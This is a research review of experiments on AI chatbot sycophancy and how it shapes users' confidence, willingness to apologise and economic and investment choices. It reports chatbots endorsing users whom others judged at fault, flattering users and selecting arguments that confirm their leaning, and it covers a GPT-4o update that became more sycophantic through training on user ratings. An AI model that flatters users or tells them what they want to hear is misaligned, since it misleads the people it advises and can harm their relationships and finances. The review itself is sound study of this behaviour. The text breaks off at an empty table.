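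Even so, the Reddit result limits how much a chatbot's approval should raise someone's confidence that they behaved well. If the forum's verdicts are correct and the models endorse every writer who did nothing wrong, approval would be about twice as likely for a blameless writer as for one at fault (100% against 51%). By the odds formula, someone who thinks there is an even chance that they behaved well should then be no more than 66% sure after a chatbot agrees with them. The figure would be lower if the models sometimes criticise blameless people.

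### One exchange about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes based on Reddit posts. The forum had blamed that person, but participants didn't know this. They read one reply that either affirmed the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions from the imagined person's point of view.

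In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers steered them towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid causing distress. The researchers also checked that the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the average rating with the sycophantic AI minus the average with the critical one.

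| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply (researchers varied its tone) | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Read a reply (researchers varied its stated source) | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Discussed a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chats matter most, because participants were judging their own behaviour. The 95% confidence intervals for the chats' effects were 0.81 to 1.26 points on participants' belief that they were in the right and 0.22 to 0.75 points on their willingness to repair, so the second effect could be quite small.

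Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had used the critical AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. The sycophantic AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments, though the researchers did not test whether adding the other person's perspective would have removed the effect.

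### Changing the tone or the label

In the first of the two reading experiments, half of the replies sounded warm and human and half sounded neutral and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that they were not responding to a friendly manner. Similarly, in the diagnosis experiment, a warm voice did not increase the effect of an AI's agreement on confidence.

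In the other reading experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who were told a person wrote the reply trusted the writer more and rated the reply's quality higher, but sycophancy affected both groups' judgement of the dispute about equally.

The Decoder, a technology news site, says these attempts to counteract the effect failed entirely. But labeling a reply as AI-written is a weak warning, because it doesn't tell users how often that AI takes the user's side. The experiment did not test a label stating that the AI sides with about half of the people whom others judge to be at fault, which might work better.

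There is some evidence that beliefs about the advisor matter. Sycophancy had larger effects on people who thought the advisor was more objective, both on how right they felt and on their willingness to repair the relationship. However, participants gave their opinion of the advisor after reading its reply, so being persuaded by the reply may have led them to see the advisor as objective.

Companies could instead change what the chatbot says. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports that De La Rosa and Madisetti tested this in 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. No real users took part, so the result does not show that the instruction would make anyone less certain.

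### A critical AI and no AI

The experiments on disputes compared a sycophantic AI with a critical one. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers told the comparison model in the reading experiments to be critical of the user but polite. No participants judged a dispute without AI, and the published differences are between ratings people gave after the exchange.

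The one-point difference in the live chats therefore has more than one possible explanation. The sycophantic AI may have made people feel more in the right than they would have felt alone, the critical AI may have made them feel less so, or both. If the critical AI caused the whole difference, the experiment would show that a frank advisor can make people readier to apologise, but would provide no evidence that an agreeable one does harm.

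The size of the differences doesn't establish whether sycophancy or criticism affected people more. The percentages in the table imply that people who dealt with the sycophantic AI rated themselves at roughly 5.1 to 5.3 for being in the right in all three experiments. Ratings after the critical AI ranged from about 3.3 in the first experiment to 4.2 in the live chats. This might suggest that criticism had the larger effect. But ratings of willingness to repair were steady at around 5 after the critical AI and varied after the sycophantic AI, which might suggest the opposite. The disputes also differed between experiments, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

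Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. The same misreading would be a problem for any chatbot that tries to stay out of a quarrel. A user who describes what they did and receives only practical suggestions may conclude that they did nothing wrong. The study could have avoided the problem by including a group that made the same ratings without consulting any AI.

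The political experiments did include people who had talked about something else, and compared with them, agreement and disagreement both had an effect. It is reasonable to expect the same in personal disputes, but people may be more attached to the belief that they behaved well than to an opinion on healthcare, and might resist criticism of their behavior more.

For some users, the critical AI is still the right comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot that always agrees, instead of an outspoken sister, misses the sister's criticism. They may end up less willing to apologise than if they had asked her, even if the chatbot has not changed their mind.

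### An ordinary chatbot, and the one people prefer

According to Lee, Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

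Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone made a better decision. People can feel they have learned something without having learned it, and they may write at length because they are thinking hard or because they are defending themselves. People reacted similarly to the default and validating chatbots, which suggests that ordinary chatbots lean towards agreement, though Cheng and colleagues' counts are more direct evidence of this. The similar reactions don't show that an ordinary chatbot makes people surer that they are right.

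Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study also chose to interact with sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the advisor with similar questions. They also rated the sycophantic AI 6–9% higher for trust in its ability and integrity.

Preferences like these can affect how companies train their models. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. According to Lee, OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an existing signal that limited sycophancy.

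But most of these comparisons offer people either agreement or opposition, and someone who prefers agreement to opposition might still like a balanced advisor best. Naveed and Fain found that making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not make it significantly more popular. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the study of thirty economic decisions, also reports evidence against a general demand for sycophancy.

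### Certainty without an answer key

Greater certainty can count as overconfidence only if the question has a correct answer. Whether a right to own guns matters more than a small reduction in deaths is partly a question of values. People may become surer of their answer because a bad argument persuaded them or because they worked out what they care about, and a certainty rating does not distinguish between the two.

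Political opinions also rest on factual beliefs, such as whether a particular law would reduce shootings. Even without knowing who is right, researchers can show that agreement makes people overconfident. Suppose one person is 60% sure that the law would work and another is 60% sure that it wouldn't. Each talks to an agreeable chatbot and becomes 70% sure. Exactly one of them is right, so their accuracy stays at 50% while their average confidence rises from 60% to 70%. The gap between their confidence and accuracy doubles from 10 points to 20. Their average Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.29, whichever of them is right.

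The argument holds only if roughly equal numbers of people are on each side and the question has a factual answer. Rathje and colleagues met the first condition, but they asked people how much they supported policies, which has no factual answer. Asking the same people to put probabilities on a few checkable claims would have brought their experiments much closer to a test of overconfidence.

In the disputes that Cheng and colleagues took from Reddit, the forum's verdict is a rough guide to who was in the right. Participants who read the sycophantic reply ended up further from that verdict than those who read the critical one. The verdict reflects the norms of one online community, although the researchers got similar results when they checked their counts of AI endorsements against the judgements of paid online workers. There is no such verdict for the conflicts in the live chats, and some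 of those participants may have been in the right.

The rating is also ambiguous because people could use it to express either how confident they are that they were right or how right they think they were. Someone who chooses 5 out of 7 may be fairly sure they behaved well, or certain that they were mostly right and partly wrong.

Willingness to apologise is closer to action, but it is still an intention. People who say they will apologise may never do it, and those who leave a chatbot feeling wronged may still apologise when they next see the other person. The letters took more effort than a rating, but writing one for researchers is much less embarrassing than making a real apology.

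Lee describes a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey does not show how many had already wanted to leave, or whether the AI encouraged them.

### People who doubt themselves too much

Agreement can improve the judgement of someone who is underconfident. A person who gives themselves a 40% chance of being right when the true figure is 60% will be better calibrated if a chatbot's encouragement raises their estimate to 55%. Similarly, a person who apologises for everything may be right to apologise less after a chatbot tells them that an argument was not their fault, but this would lower their score on Cheng and colleagues' willingness-to-repair scale.

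Users report that validation can help. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, several participants valued hearing that their feelings made sense or that their efforts were worthwhile. One wished the chatbot had challenged them more. Another said it had not changed their view but had been useful as "validation that there isn't something I'm missing". That reassurance is justified only if the chatbot would have pointed out anything the user had missed.

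Emotional support also has value apart from its effect on judgement. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and a boost to self-esteem like those they usually get from people close to them. But over time it also made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding.

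The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research by Zuo that varies both the numerical answers an AI gives and the words around them. The hope is that an AI could offer more verbal encouragement to an unconfident new employee and plain facts to an experienced manager. Changing only the wording, and not the facts, seems sensible if one-sided facts are what make people more certain. But the AI would need to know who is underconfident, and a hesitant manner is a poor guide, because a new employee who sounds unsure of a plan may have noticed that it is bad.

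## Thirty economic decisions with and without a chatbot

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people believed or said they would do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, is the broadest test of what people choose after talking to a chatbot. It covers 30 kinds of decision, 24 of them with real money at stake, and includes a control condition in which people decided without AI.

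### Ten tasks each

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 adults in the United States and gave each ten tasks, picked at random from the 30. In one task, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, chose how many counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, or estimated the tax on an income of $50,000. The tasks came from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not hand-pick tasks where they expected a chatbot to do harm.

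After reading about a task, participants clicked one of two buttons to show their initial leaning. In the giving task, for instance, they could lean towards sending little or nothing, or a substantial amount. For about a third of their tasks, chosen at random, they then went straight to the decision. For another third they first talked to a "baseline" chatbot, and for the rest to a more sycophantic one.

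The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and reply in about two sentences. The more sycophantic version had one more instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. GPT-5.2 ran half of the chats and GPT-4o the other half. Each chat opened with a prepared message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, so the chatbot had this information before it replied. Participants edited the message only 14% of the time.

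Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes. Participants then made their final decision and said how sure they were of it. At the end, the researchers picked one of each person's tasks at random to count for real.

### Measuring whether people moved apart

If a chatbot agrees with everyone, people who lean in opposite directions might end up further apart than if they had decided alone. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann labelled one direction in each task "up" and the other "down", so in the giving task, up means sending more. They measured choices in standard deviations, a unit of spread that puts dollars, hours and percentages on one scale.

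Without a chat, people who leaned up went on to choose 1.03 standard deviations higher, on average, than people who leaned down. Divergence is the change that a chat makes to this gap:

divergence = (effect of the chat on people leaning up) − (effect of the chat on people leaning down)

A positive divergence means the two groups moved apart, and a negative one means they moved closer together. After talking to the baseline chatbot, people leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than people who leaned the same way and had no chat. People leaning down chose 0.103 higher than their no-chat counterparts. Divergence was therefore −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216, so the original gap shrank by about a fifth.

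| Compared with no chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Change in choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Divergence in choices | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Divergence in confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 |

The more sycophantic chatbot barely changed people's choices compared with no chat. The estimate of −0.033 could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.04, so if this chatbot did push people apart, the effect was small.

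The measure can miss an overall increase in risk-taking. Suppose that, without a chat, bold investors would put $700 of their $1,000 into the stock fund and cautious ones would put in $300. If a chatbot moved the bold investors to $800 and the cautious ones to $500, the gap would shrink from $400 to $300 and the measure would show convergence, even though both groups had taken more risk.

### How sycophantic the chatbots were

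The convergence is notable because the baseline chatbot wasn't neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up across the tasks and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Claude also rated the baseline chatbot as more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 tasks.

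Research assistants who checked 160 of the conversations rated the baseline chatbot's agreement at 5.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 is neutral. Claude gave the same chats 7.5, so people may experience the baseline chatbot as only mildly agreeable. The research assistants still rated the more sycophantic version about a point higher than the baseline, so the two versions clearly differed.

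One of the published conversations illustrates how such a chatbot could make someone hold back. A participant was leaning towards committing to more of the counting jobs. The chatbot calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes' work, and warned that the counting might become tedious. It also praised the participant's plan to treat the jobs as a game. By Claude's count, it gave three reasons for taking more jobs and three against, and the participant settled on ten.

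### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers and asked them to predict the result. Most were recruited through the mailing lists of societies for experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that people would diverge if it was. Only 10% predicted at least as much convergence as the experiment found. Economists and computer scientists, junior and senior, gave similar answers.

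Most of the experts who predicted convergence seem to have expected it for a different reason. Almost three-quarters of them thought sycophancy would backfire, perhaps because people would see through the flattery and reconsider. In that case, the more sycophantic chatbot would have produced more convergence than the baseline one, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of all the experts predicted both that the baseline chatbot would produce convergence and that sycophancy would reduce it.

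The experts expected a modest effect but got its direction wrong. In the 110 cases where they also gave separate predictions for individual tasks, they predicted an average divergence of 0.08 standard deviations, rising to 0.13 for tasks with a moral side.

### How solid the convergence is

The estimate was negative, indicating convergence, in 25 of the 30 tasks, and it was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in ten. The only task with marginally significant divergence asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and with 30 tasks, one such result could easily arise by chance. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between objective and subjective tasks, moral and non-moral tasks, or simple and complex tasks, but the estimates for some groups are imprecise. For the eight moral tasks, the estimate was −0.070, which could be due to chance.

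About a third of the overall convergence may come from how three of the 30 tasks were set up. These tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who already leans towards cooperating can't move further in that direction, so any change of mind narrows the gap between people's choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's stated certainty about which option was better, the convergence across all 30 tasks fell to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still clearly different from zero.

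The control group also went straight from the leaning to the decision, while everyone else spent about three minutes discussing it. Some of the convergence might come from having longer to think. Longer chats did not bring more convergence than shorter ones, but this is a weak test because the chats varied in length by only a minute and a half. A better test would have included a group that spent three minutes writing down their own reasons.

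### Surer, and also more accurate

After choosing, participants said how certain they were that their choice was close to the best one. The baseline chat raised this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in the seven tasks with a correct answer, and by 0.12 in the rest. Accuracy in those seven tasks also rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the added confidence was warranted.

The figures of 0.14 and 0.12 measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other. The first is relative to the spread of people's stated certainty and the second to the spread of their errors. Suppose that 0.14 standard deviations of certainty amounts to 3.5 percentage points. The chat would then have reduced people's overconfidence if it raised the share whose answers were close enough to the truth by five points, but increased it if that share rose by only two points.

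Researchers could calculate each group's overconfidence gap from the data the experiment collected. In the tax task, for example, the correct answer is $10,500, and each participant gave a probability that the right answer lay within a certain distance of their own. The effects in standard deviations alone do not establish whether the chat improved or worsened calibration.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more than the baseline chatbot did, but reduced their errors less. The difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

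Participants answered a second question about confidence. In the giving task, for example, someone who sent more than $1.50 said how certain they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. Conlon and Schwardmann used these answers to measure how confident people were in the direction of their initial leaning. The baseline chatbot did not make this confidence diverge. If anything, people leaning in opposite directions moved slightly closer together (−0.072), though this result was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between tasks and between people.

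The more sycophantic chatbot did make confidence diverge, by 0.120 standard deviations, and the adjustment made almost no difference to this result. Compared with people who had not talked to any AI, its users became more confident that they had been leaning the right way. The gap in confidence between the two groups was 0.80 standard deviations without a chat, so it grew by about 15%. In this experiment, strong confirming feedback made people more confident in the direction they leaned but did not make their choices more extreme.

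That does not mean they are overconfident, because most of the 30 tasks have no correct answer. The calculation described above would be needed to tell whether they are overconfident on the seven that do.

### Risk and the portfolio

Seven of the tasks involved risk. Across these, the divergence was −0.086 with the baseline chatbot and +0.049 with the more sycophantic one, and either figure could easily be due to chance. So there is no good evidence that talking to a chatbot moved the choices of cautious and adventurous people further apart.

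These averages don't show whether people took more risk overall, because a higher answer is not always riskier. Investing more in the portfolio task is riskier, as is producing more goods for an uncertain market in another task. But in a task about a farmer storing water against bad weather, a higher answer means saving more water, which is cautious. If a chatbot made everyone bolder, some of the changes would be positive and others negative, and they would tend to cancel out.

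The portfolio task is the closest to the investor in the opening example. The savings account paid a guaranteed 2%, while the stock fund had historically returned around 5% a year but could fall. In the task-by-task results, the gap between people who leaned towards the fund and people who leaned towards savings did not widen significantly after a baseline chat. As in the example of the bold and cautious investors, that gap does not show whether people overall put more money into the fund. With only about 170 people per condition in each task, even a fairly large change would be hard to detect.

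Taken together, the results for the five financial tasks show a hint of caution. People who leaned up chose 0.173 standard deviations lower after the baseline chat and 0.189 lower after the more sycophantic one, while people who leaned down hardly changed. In two tasks, leaning up meant putting more into the stock fund or forecasting larger gains for the stock market. In the other three, it meant saving more of a small payment for a week, paying more to lease a hybrid car or estimating a higher tax bill. The chatbots may have made people less optimistic about stocks, or may only have corrected some high tax estimates.

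The stakes were also very low. If the researchers selected a participant's portfolio decision for payment, they would pay 1/350 of the portfolio's value after a year. If the fund gained 5%, someone who put everything into it would receive $3.00, and someone who kept everything in savings would receive $2.91. If the fund lost 20%, the investor would receive 63 cents less than the saver. People who feel more confident may not bother to act on it when the sums are too small for them to care about.

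### Expecting some flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's information outweighed its bias. They present a simple model of how this could happen when users expect some flattery and discount it.

Suppose one investor thinks that $700 of the $1,000 belongs in the fund and another thinks $300. The chatbot's best estimate is $450, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards each user's view, so it recommends $550 to the first investor and $350 to the second. If both expect this shift, the first subtracts $100 and the second adds $100, and both recover the $450 estimate. If they then give that estimate a weight of one quarter and their own view three quarters, they choose $637.50 and $337.50, which narrows the gap between them from $400 to $300.

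In general, if the users start out a distance D apart, the chatbot shades its advice by β, they expect it to shade by b, and they give the advice a weight w, then

divergence = w × [2(β − b) − D]

The shading counts twice because it moves the two users in opposite directions. When they expect the right amount of shading, β − b is zero and the result is always negative, so advice brings the users together. When the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect, they converge less. The model therefore accounts for the effect of the extra instruction, which participants did not know about.

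However, the convergence does not prove that people discount flattery. If both investors took the chatbot's advice at face value, with b equal to zero, they would choose $662.50 and $312.50, and the gap would still fall to $350. Such trusting users would move apart only if the chatbot shaded its advice by more than $200, half the original gap. On average, it would have to tell bold people to be bolder than they intended and cautious people to be more cautious. A chatbot that only agrees that $700 is right gives a trusting investor no reason to choose $800.

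But it does give that investor a reason to feel surer of $700. In this kind of model, every piece of advice makes the user more certain, even advice that repeats what they already think. This could explain why the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence in their leaning without changing their choices. The trusting investor would end up too sure, like the user who mistakes a sycophantic advisor for an independent one.

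Differences between users give some support to discounting. People who used AI at least weekly converged more after a baseline chat than people who used it less (−0.260 against −0.096, p = 0.02), perhaps because they had learned what to expect. Those who already asked AI for personal advice converged even with the more sycophantic chatbot (−0.114), while the others moved apart slightly, though not significantly (+0.068). People who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI ought to discount it most, but they converged no more than anyone else after a baseline chat and somewhat more with the more sycophantic version, a borderline difference (p = 0.06). With this many group comparisons, a few differences would look meaningful by chance.

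The chatbot's arguments seem to have mattered more than its manner. In the baseline chats, the gap between the two groups was about 0.32 standard deviations wider for each additional argument supporting the user's leaning, and about 0.24 narrower for each argument against it. Flattery was the weakest predictor of what people chose. In the political experiments, too, one-sided facts affected certainty more than validation did. But participants helped steer these conversations, so someone who already had doubts may have drawn objections out of the chatbot.

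In the number-rule experiment, by contrast, the AI was people's only source of evidence, and selected examples left them surer of wrong rules. Biased advice may have done less damage in the economic decisions because participants had the full rules of each task from the start and could check an argument against them.

### Other chatbots, and what users want

These results would be too reassuring if the baseline chatbot were less sycophantic than most. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy has shown no significant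 trend since 2024.

The chatbot's instructions do not seem to have made it unusually frank either. When the researchers dropped the request for short replies, the answers doubled in length, but the share of supporting arguments stayed about the same. Removing a sentence that told the chatbot it was taking part in a research study also made little difference.

The comparison across models covers only the first reply to a short message about an economic task. A chatbot may behave differently after weeks of conversation. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found more inappropriate agreement when a model had a profile of its user.

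Companies might still make their chatbots more sycophantic if users wanted that. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they would like the same chatbot again, knowing that the answer might count. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a borderline result. These differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if people wanted more flattery. Participants preferred the newer model by a larger margin, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

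Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic AI to a critical one. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because their participants chose between a chatbot that was already agreeable and one that was even more agreeable. They may have liked the agreement they were getting without wanting more.

The chats did not produce more divergence in the tasks people wanted help with, which is some evidence against the concern that people turn to AI for the decisions where it misleads them. Before most tasks, participants said whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with a chatbot. They were more interested in discussing complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less interested in discussing moral ones.

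### Leanings a few minutes old

Participants had usually never faced these decisions before. They read the rules, clicked a button and began talking to a chatbot moments later, so they had invested nothing in their initial leaning and had told nobody about it. An investor who has followed a company for months and boasted about it to friends would probably be harder to dissuade. That investor may also know more than the chatbot, which would have less to add than it did in an unfamiliar puzzle about horses or fishing. Sycophancy could then have more influence because there would be less information to offset it.

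Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity, citing the experiments on politics and personal disputes. But those experiments recorded opinions and intentions, so they do not show that people would have acted differently from the participants in this study.

Each chat also ended within four minutes and the next one concerned a different task, so the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated had no chance to develop. Participants did not become more susceptible as the session went on, since convergence was −0.179 in the first five tasks and −0.236 in the last five, but this may not hold for someone who discusses one investment every evening for a month.

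Chatbots could also have better information outside the laboratory. The prepared messages left out many of the figures. In the giving task, for instance, the message described the risk only as "a chance" of the money getting lost. A person who pastes in a company's accounts gives a chatbot much more information, which an agreeable chatbot could use to correct the person's plan or to find more reasons for it.

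## Investment experiments with chatbots

The study of thirty decisions compared talking to a chatbot with deciding alone, but investors who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine instead. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) had 374 people make an investment decision with real payments, using a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no extra information.

### Entering the stock market

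In LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, participants first chose between a standard stock fund, a matched fund with environmental, social and governance standards, and cash, knowing only the names of the investments. They then reconsidered their choice, some with a chatbot, some with a search engine and some with neither. Those who chose cash kept the money they started with, and the others received that amount adjusted for their fund's return. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown without its name.

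People with the chatbot were significantly more likely than people in the other two groups to enter the stock market and stay invested. The results also suggest that using the chatbot made investing seem easier and made people more confident in their choices.

A chatbot that merely agreed with everyone's first choice would not have produced this pattern, because it would have kept more people in cash. The drop in perceived difficulty is a more natural explanation. Someone who wants to invest but doesn't know what an index fund is can get a one-sentence answer from a chatbot, whereas a search engine returns a page of links. The extra confidence does not show that people were overconfident, because one fund's return can't establish whether choosing it was a good decision.

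Damm and colleagues also found that participants could use the chatbot to confirm and strengthen beliefs the researchers had induced. They could do this even if the chatbot was not biased, by prompting it to support what they wanted to believe. Inducing the beliefs helps rule out the possibility that participants already knew something that supported their views.

Users can get one-sided answers without meaning to, for example by asking only why sustainable funds beat the market and not why they lag behind it. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that narrow searches on Google and ChatGPT limited how far people changed their minds. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had limited success, but redesigning the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers encouraged them to update their beliefs.

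### When more risk is an improvement

Someone who moves from cash into a stock fund takes more risk but may also be correcting a mistake. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) lists avoiding the stock market altogether as a costly behaviour, alongside panic selling and putting too much money into a single asset.

A standard approximation in finance shows why the first step into the market usually helps. Suppose an investor puts a share w of their savings into a fund that earns μ − r more per year, on average, than a savings account. The fund's volatility is σ, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The benefit of the investment, expressed as an equivalent increase in a guaranteed return, is roughly

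w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

A small investment in a fund with a positive expected premium is better than none, because the expected gain grows in proportion to w while the penalty for risk grows with w². If the fund earns an extra 4% with a volatility of 20%, and γ is 2, the benefit is 0.04w − 0.04w². Investing half of one's savings is then worth an extra guaranteed return of one percentage point a year, while investing everything is worth no more than investing nothing.

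The choice of investment matters as much as the amount. If the investor instead puts half of their savings into a single company with the same expected return and twice the volatility, the risk counts four times as heavily against the investment. They are then two percentage points a year worse off than if they had kept everything in the savings account. A chatbot that makes people readier to invest could therefore help someone who buys a broad fund and harm someone who buys shares in one small company.

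In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write prompts for help with spending and investing. They put such prompts to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the answers. Stanford GSB notes that the simulations included job losses and stock market slumps. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the chatbots consistently recommended saving more during working years, investing heavily in diversified stock funds and reducing exposure to stocks after age 45. This advice was closer to standard economic models than people's actual behaviour is. Real people, unlike the simulated ones, may follow only the parts of the advice they like.

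Whether participants who entered the market made a good decision depends on what they already owned. The approximation supports a first investment in stocks, but it gives someone whose savings are already all in the market no reason to add more.

### Taking credit for the chatbot's work

Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, tested another way chatbots might make investors bolder. A person who analyses a company in conversation with a chatbot may lose track of who did the work and credit themselves with the chatbot's abilities.

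In the first of three experiments, 264 accounting students read earnings reports from two invented sportswear companies and answered five questions about each. One group typed questions to "FinGPT", a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and watched its replies appear word by word. A second group saw matching answers already written on the page, and a third had no AI. All the students then rated how well they could answer questions about another company's report without help, and took a ten-question quiz on the two reports they had read.

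| Group | Self-rated ability without help (1–11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |
| Read FinGPT's answers | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| Chatted with FinGPT | 6.69 | 6.05 |

Croom assigned the students to groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally able on average. Those who chatted would have been right to rate themselves higher only if chatting had taught them more, and the quiz suggests that it taught them less than reading did. But the students never analysed a third company alone, so we can't tell whether those who chatted overestimated their ability or the others underestimated theirs. The difference in self-ratings between chatting and reading was also significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036).

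In the second experiment, all 120 students typed their own questions. One version of FinGPT replied immediately in a running conversation. The other took 30 seconds to answer, showed only one reply at a time and mixed in information the student hadn't asked for. Students with the more conversational version again rated their unaided ability higher (6.66 against 6.13), though the difference was not quite significant even in a one-sided test (p = 0.052).

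In the third experiment, Croom had 389 people with stock market experience evaluate one of the companies as a possible investment. Some answered questions that required interpretation, such as which regions contributed most to the company's performance and what this indicated, while others only looked up figures. Participants rated how attractive the investment was and how likely they were to make it, on scales from 0 to 100. They then said how comfortable they felt about their ability to evaluate it.

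People who chatted felt more comfortable about their ability than people who read the same answers on the harder questions (8.48 against 7.89 out of 11), but not on the easier ones (7.84 against 8.09). Their willingness to invest was about 2.5 points higher in both cases, and this overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). If feeling more able were the main reason for investing, the difference in willingness to invest should have been larger on the harder questions.

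Croom nevertheless concludes that interactivity increases willingness to invest, based on a statistical analysis of an indirect path in which chatting raises people's opinion of their ability, which in turn raises their willingness to invest. This path was significant for the harder questions. But people rated their ability after saying whether they would invest, so some may have felt able to judge the company because they had just endorsed it. Optimistic people might also rate both their ability and their willingness to invest highly. In addition, nobody committed any money to the company. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that chatting can raise investors' opinion of their own ability, but weak evidence that it makes them invest more.

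This illusion is separate from the effect of agreement. Participants did not first tell FinGPT what they thought of the company, and the two versions gave the same information, so neither confirmed a plan. A chatbot that criticised every plan might produce the same illusion if it were as conversational. The two effects could also reinforce each other if an investor mistakes the chatbot's analysis for their own and then treats its agreement as an independent second opinion.

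### Fraudulent schemes and eager investors

An investor who feels more capable after a chat is in less danger if the chatbot objects to very bad plans. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether seven AI models would object to such plans when an investor wanted approval. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3.

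The preregistered experiment used twelve investments. Three were ordinary and low-risk, such as a fund tracking the S&P 500 index, and three were legitimate but riskier, such as an unregulated peer-to-peer lending platform. The other six were fraudulent or promised returns no genuine fund could plausibly produce, such as 40% a year with no volatility.

A scripted investor began half of the 3,360 conversations by asking for an honest assessment and the other half by expressing enthusiasm. In the next messages, the investor pressed the models further, for example by claiming to have done research or saying that other people were investing. For comparison, 1,201 American adults each played the advisor for one of the investments.

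| Type of investment | AI models endorsed it | Human advisors endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
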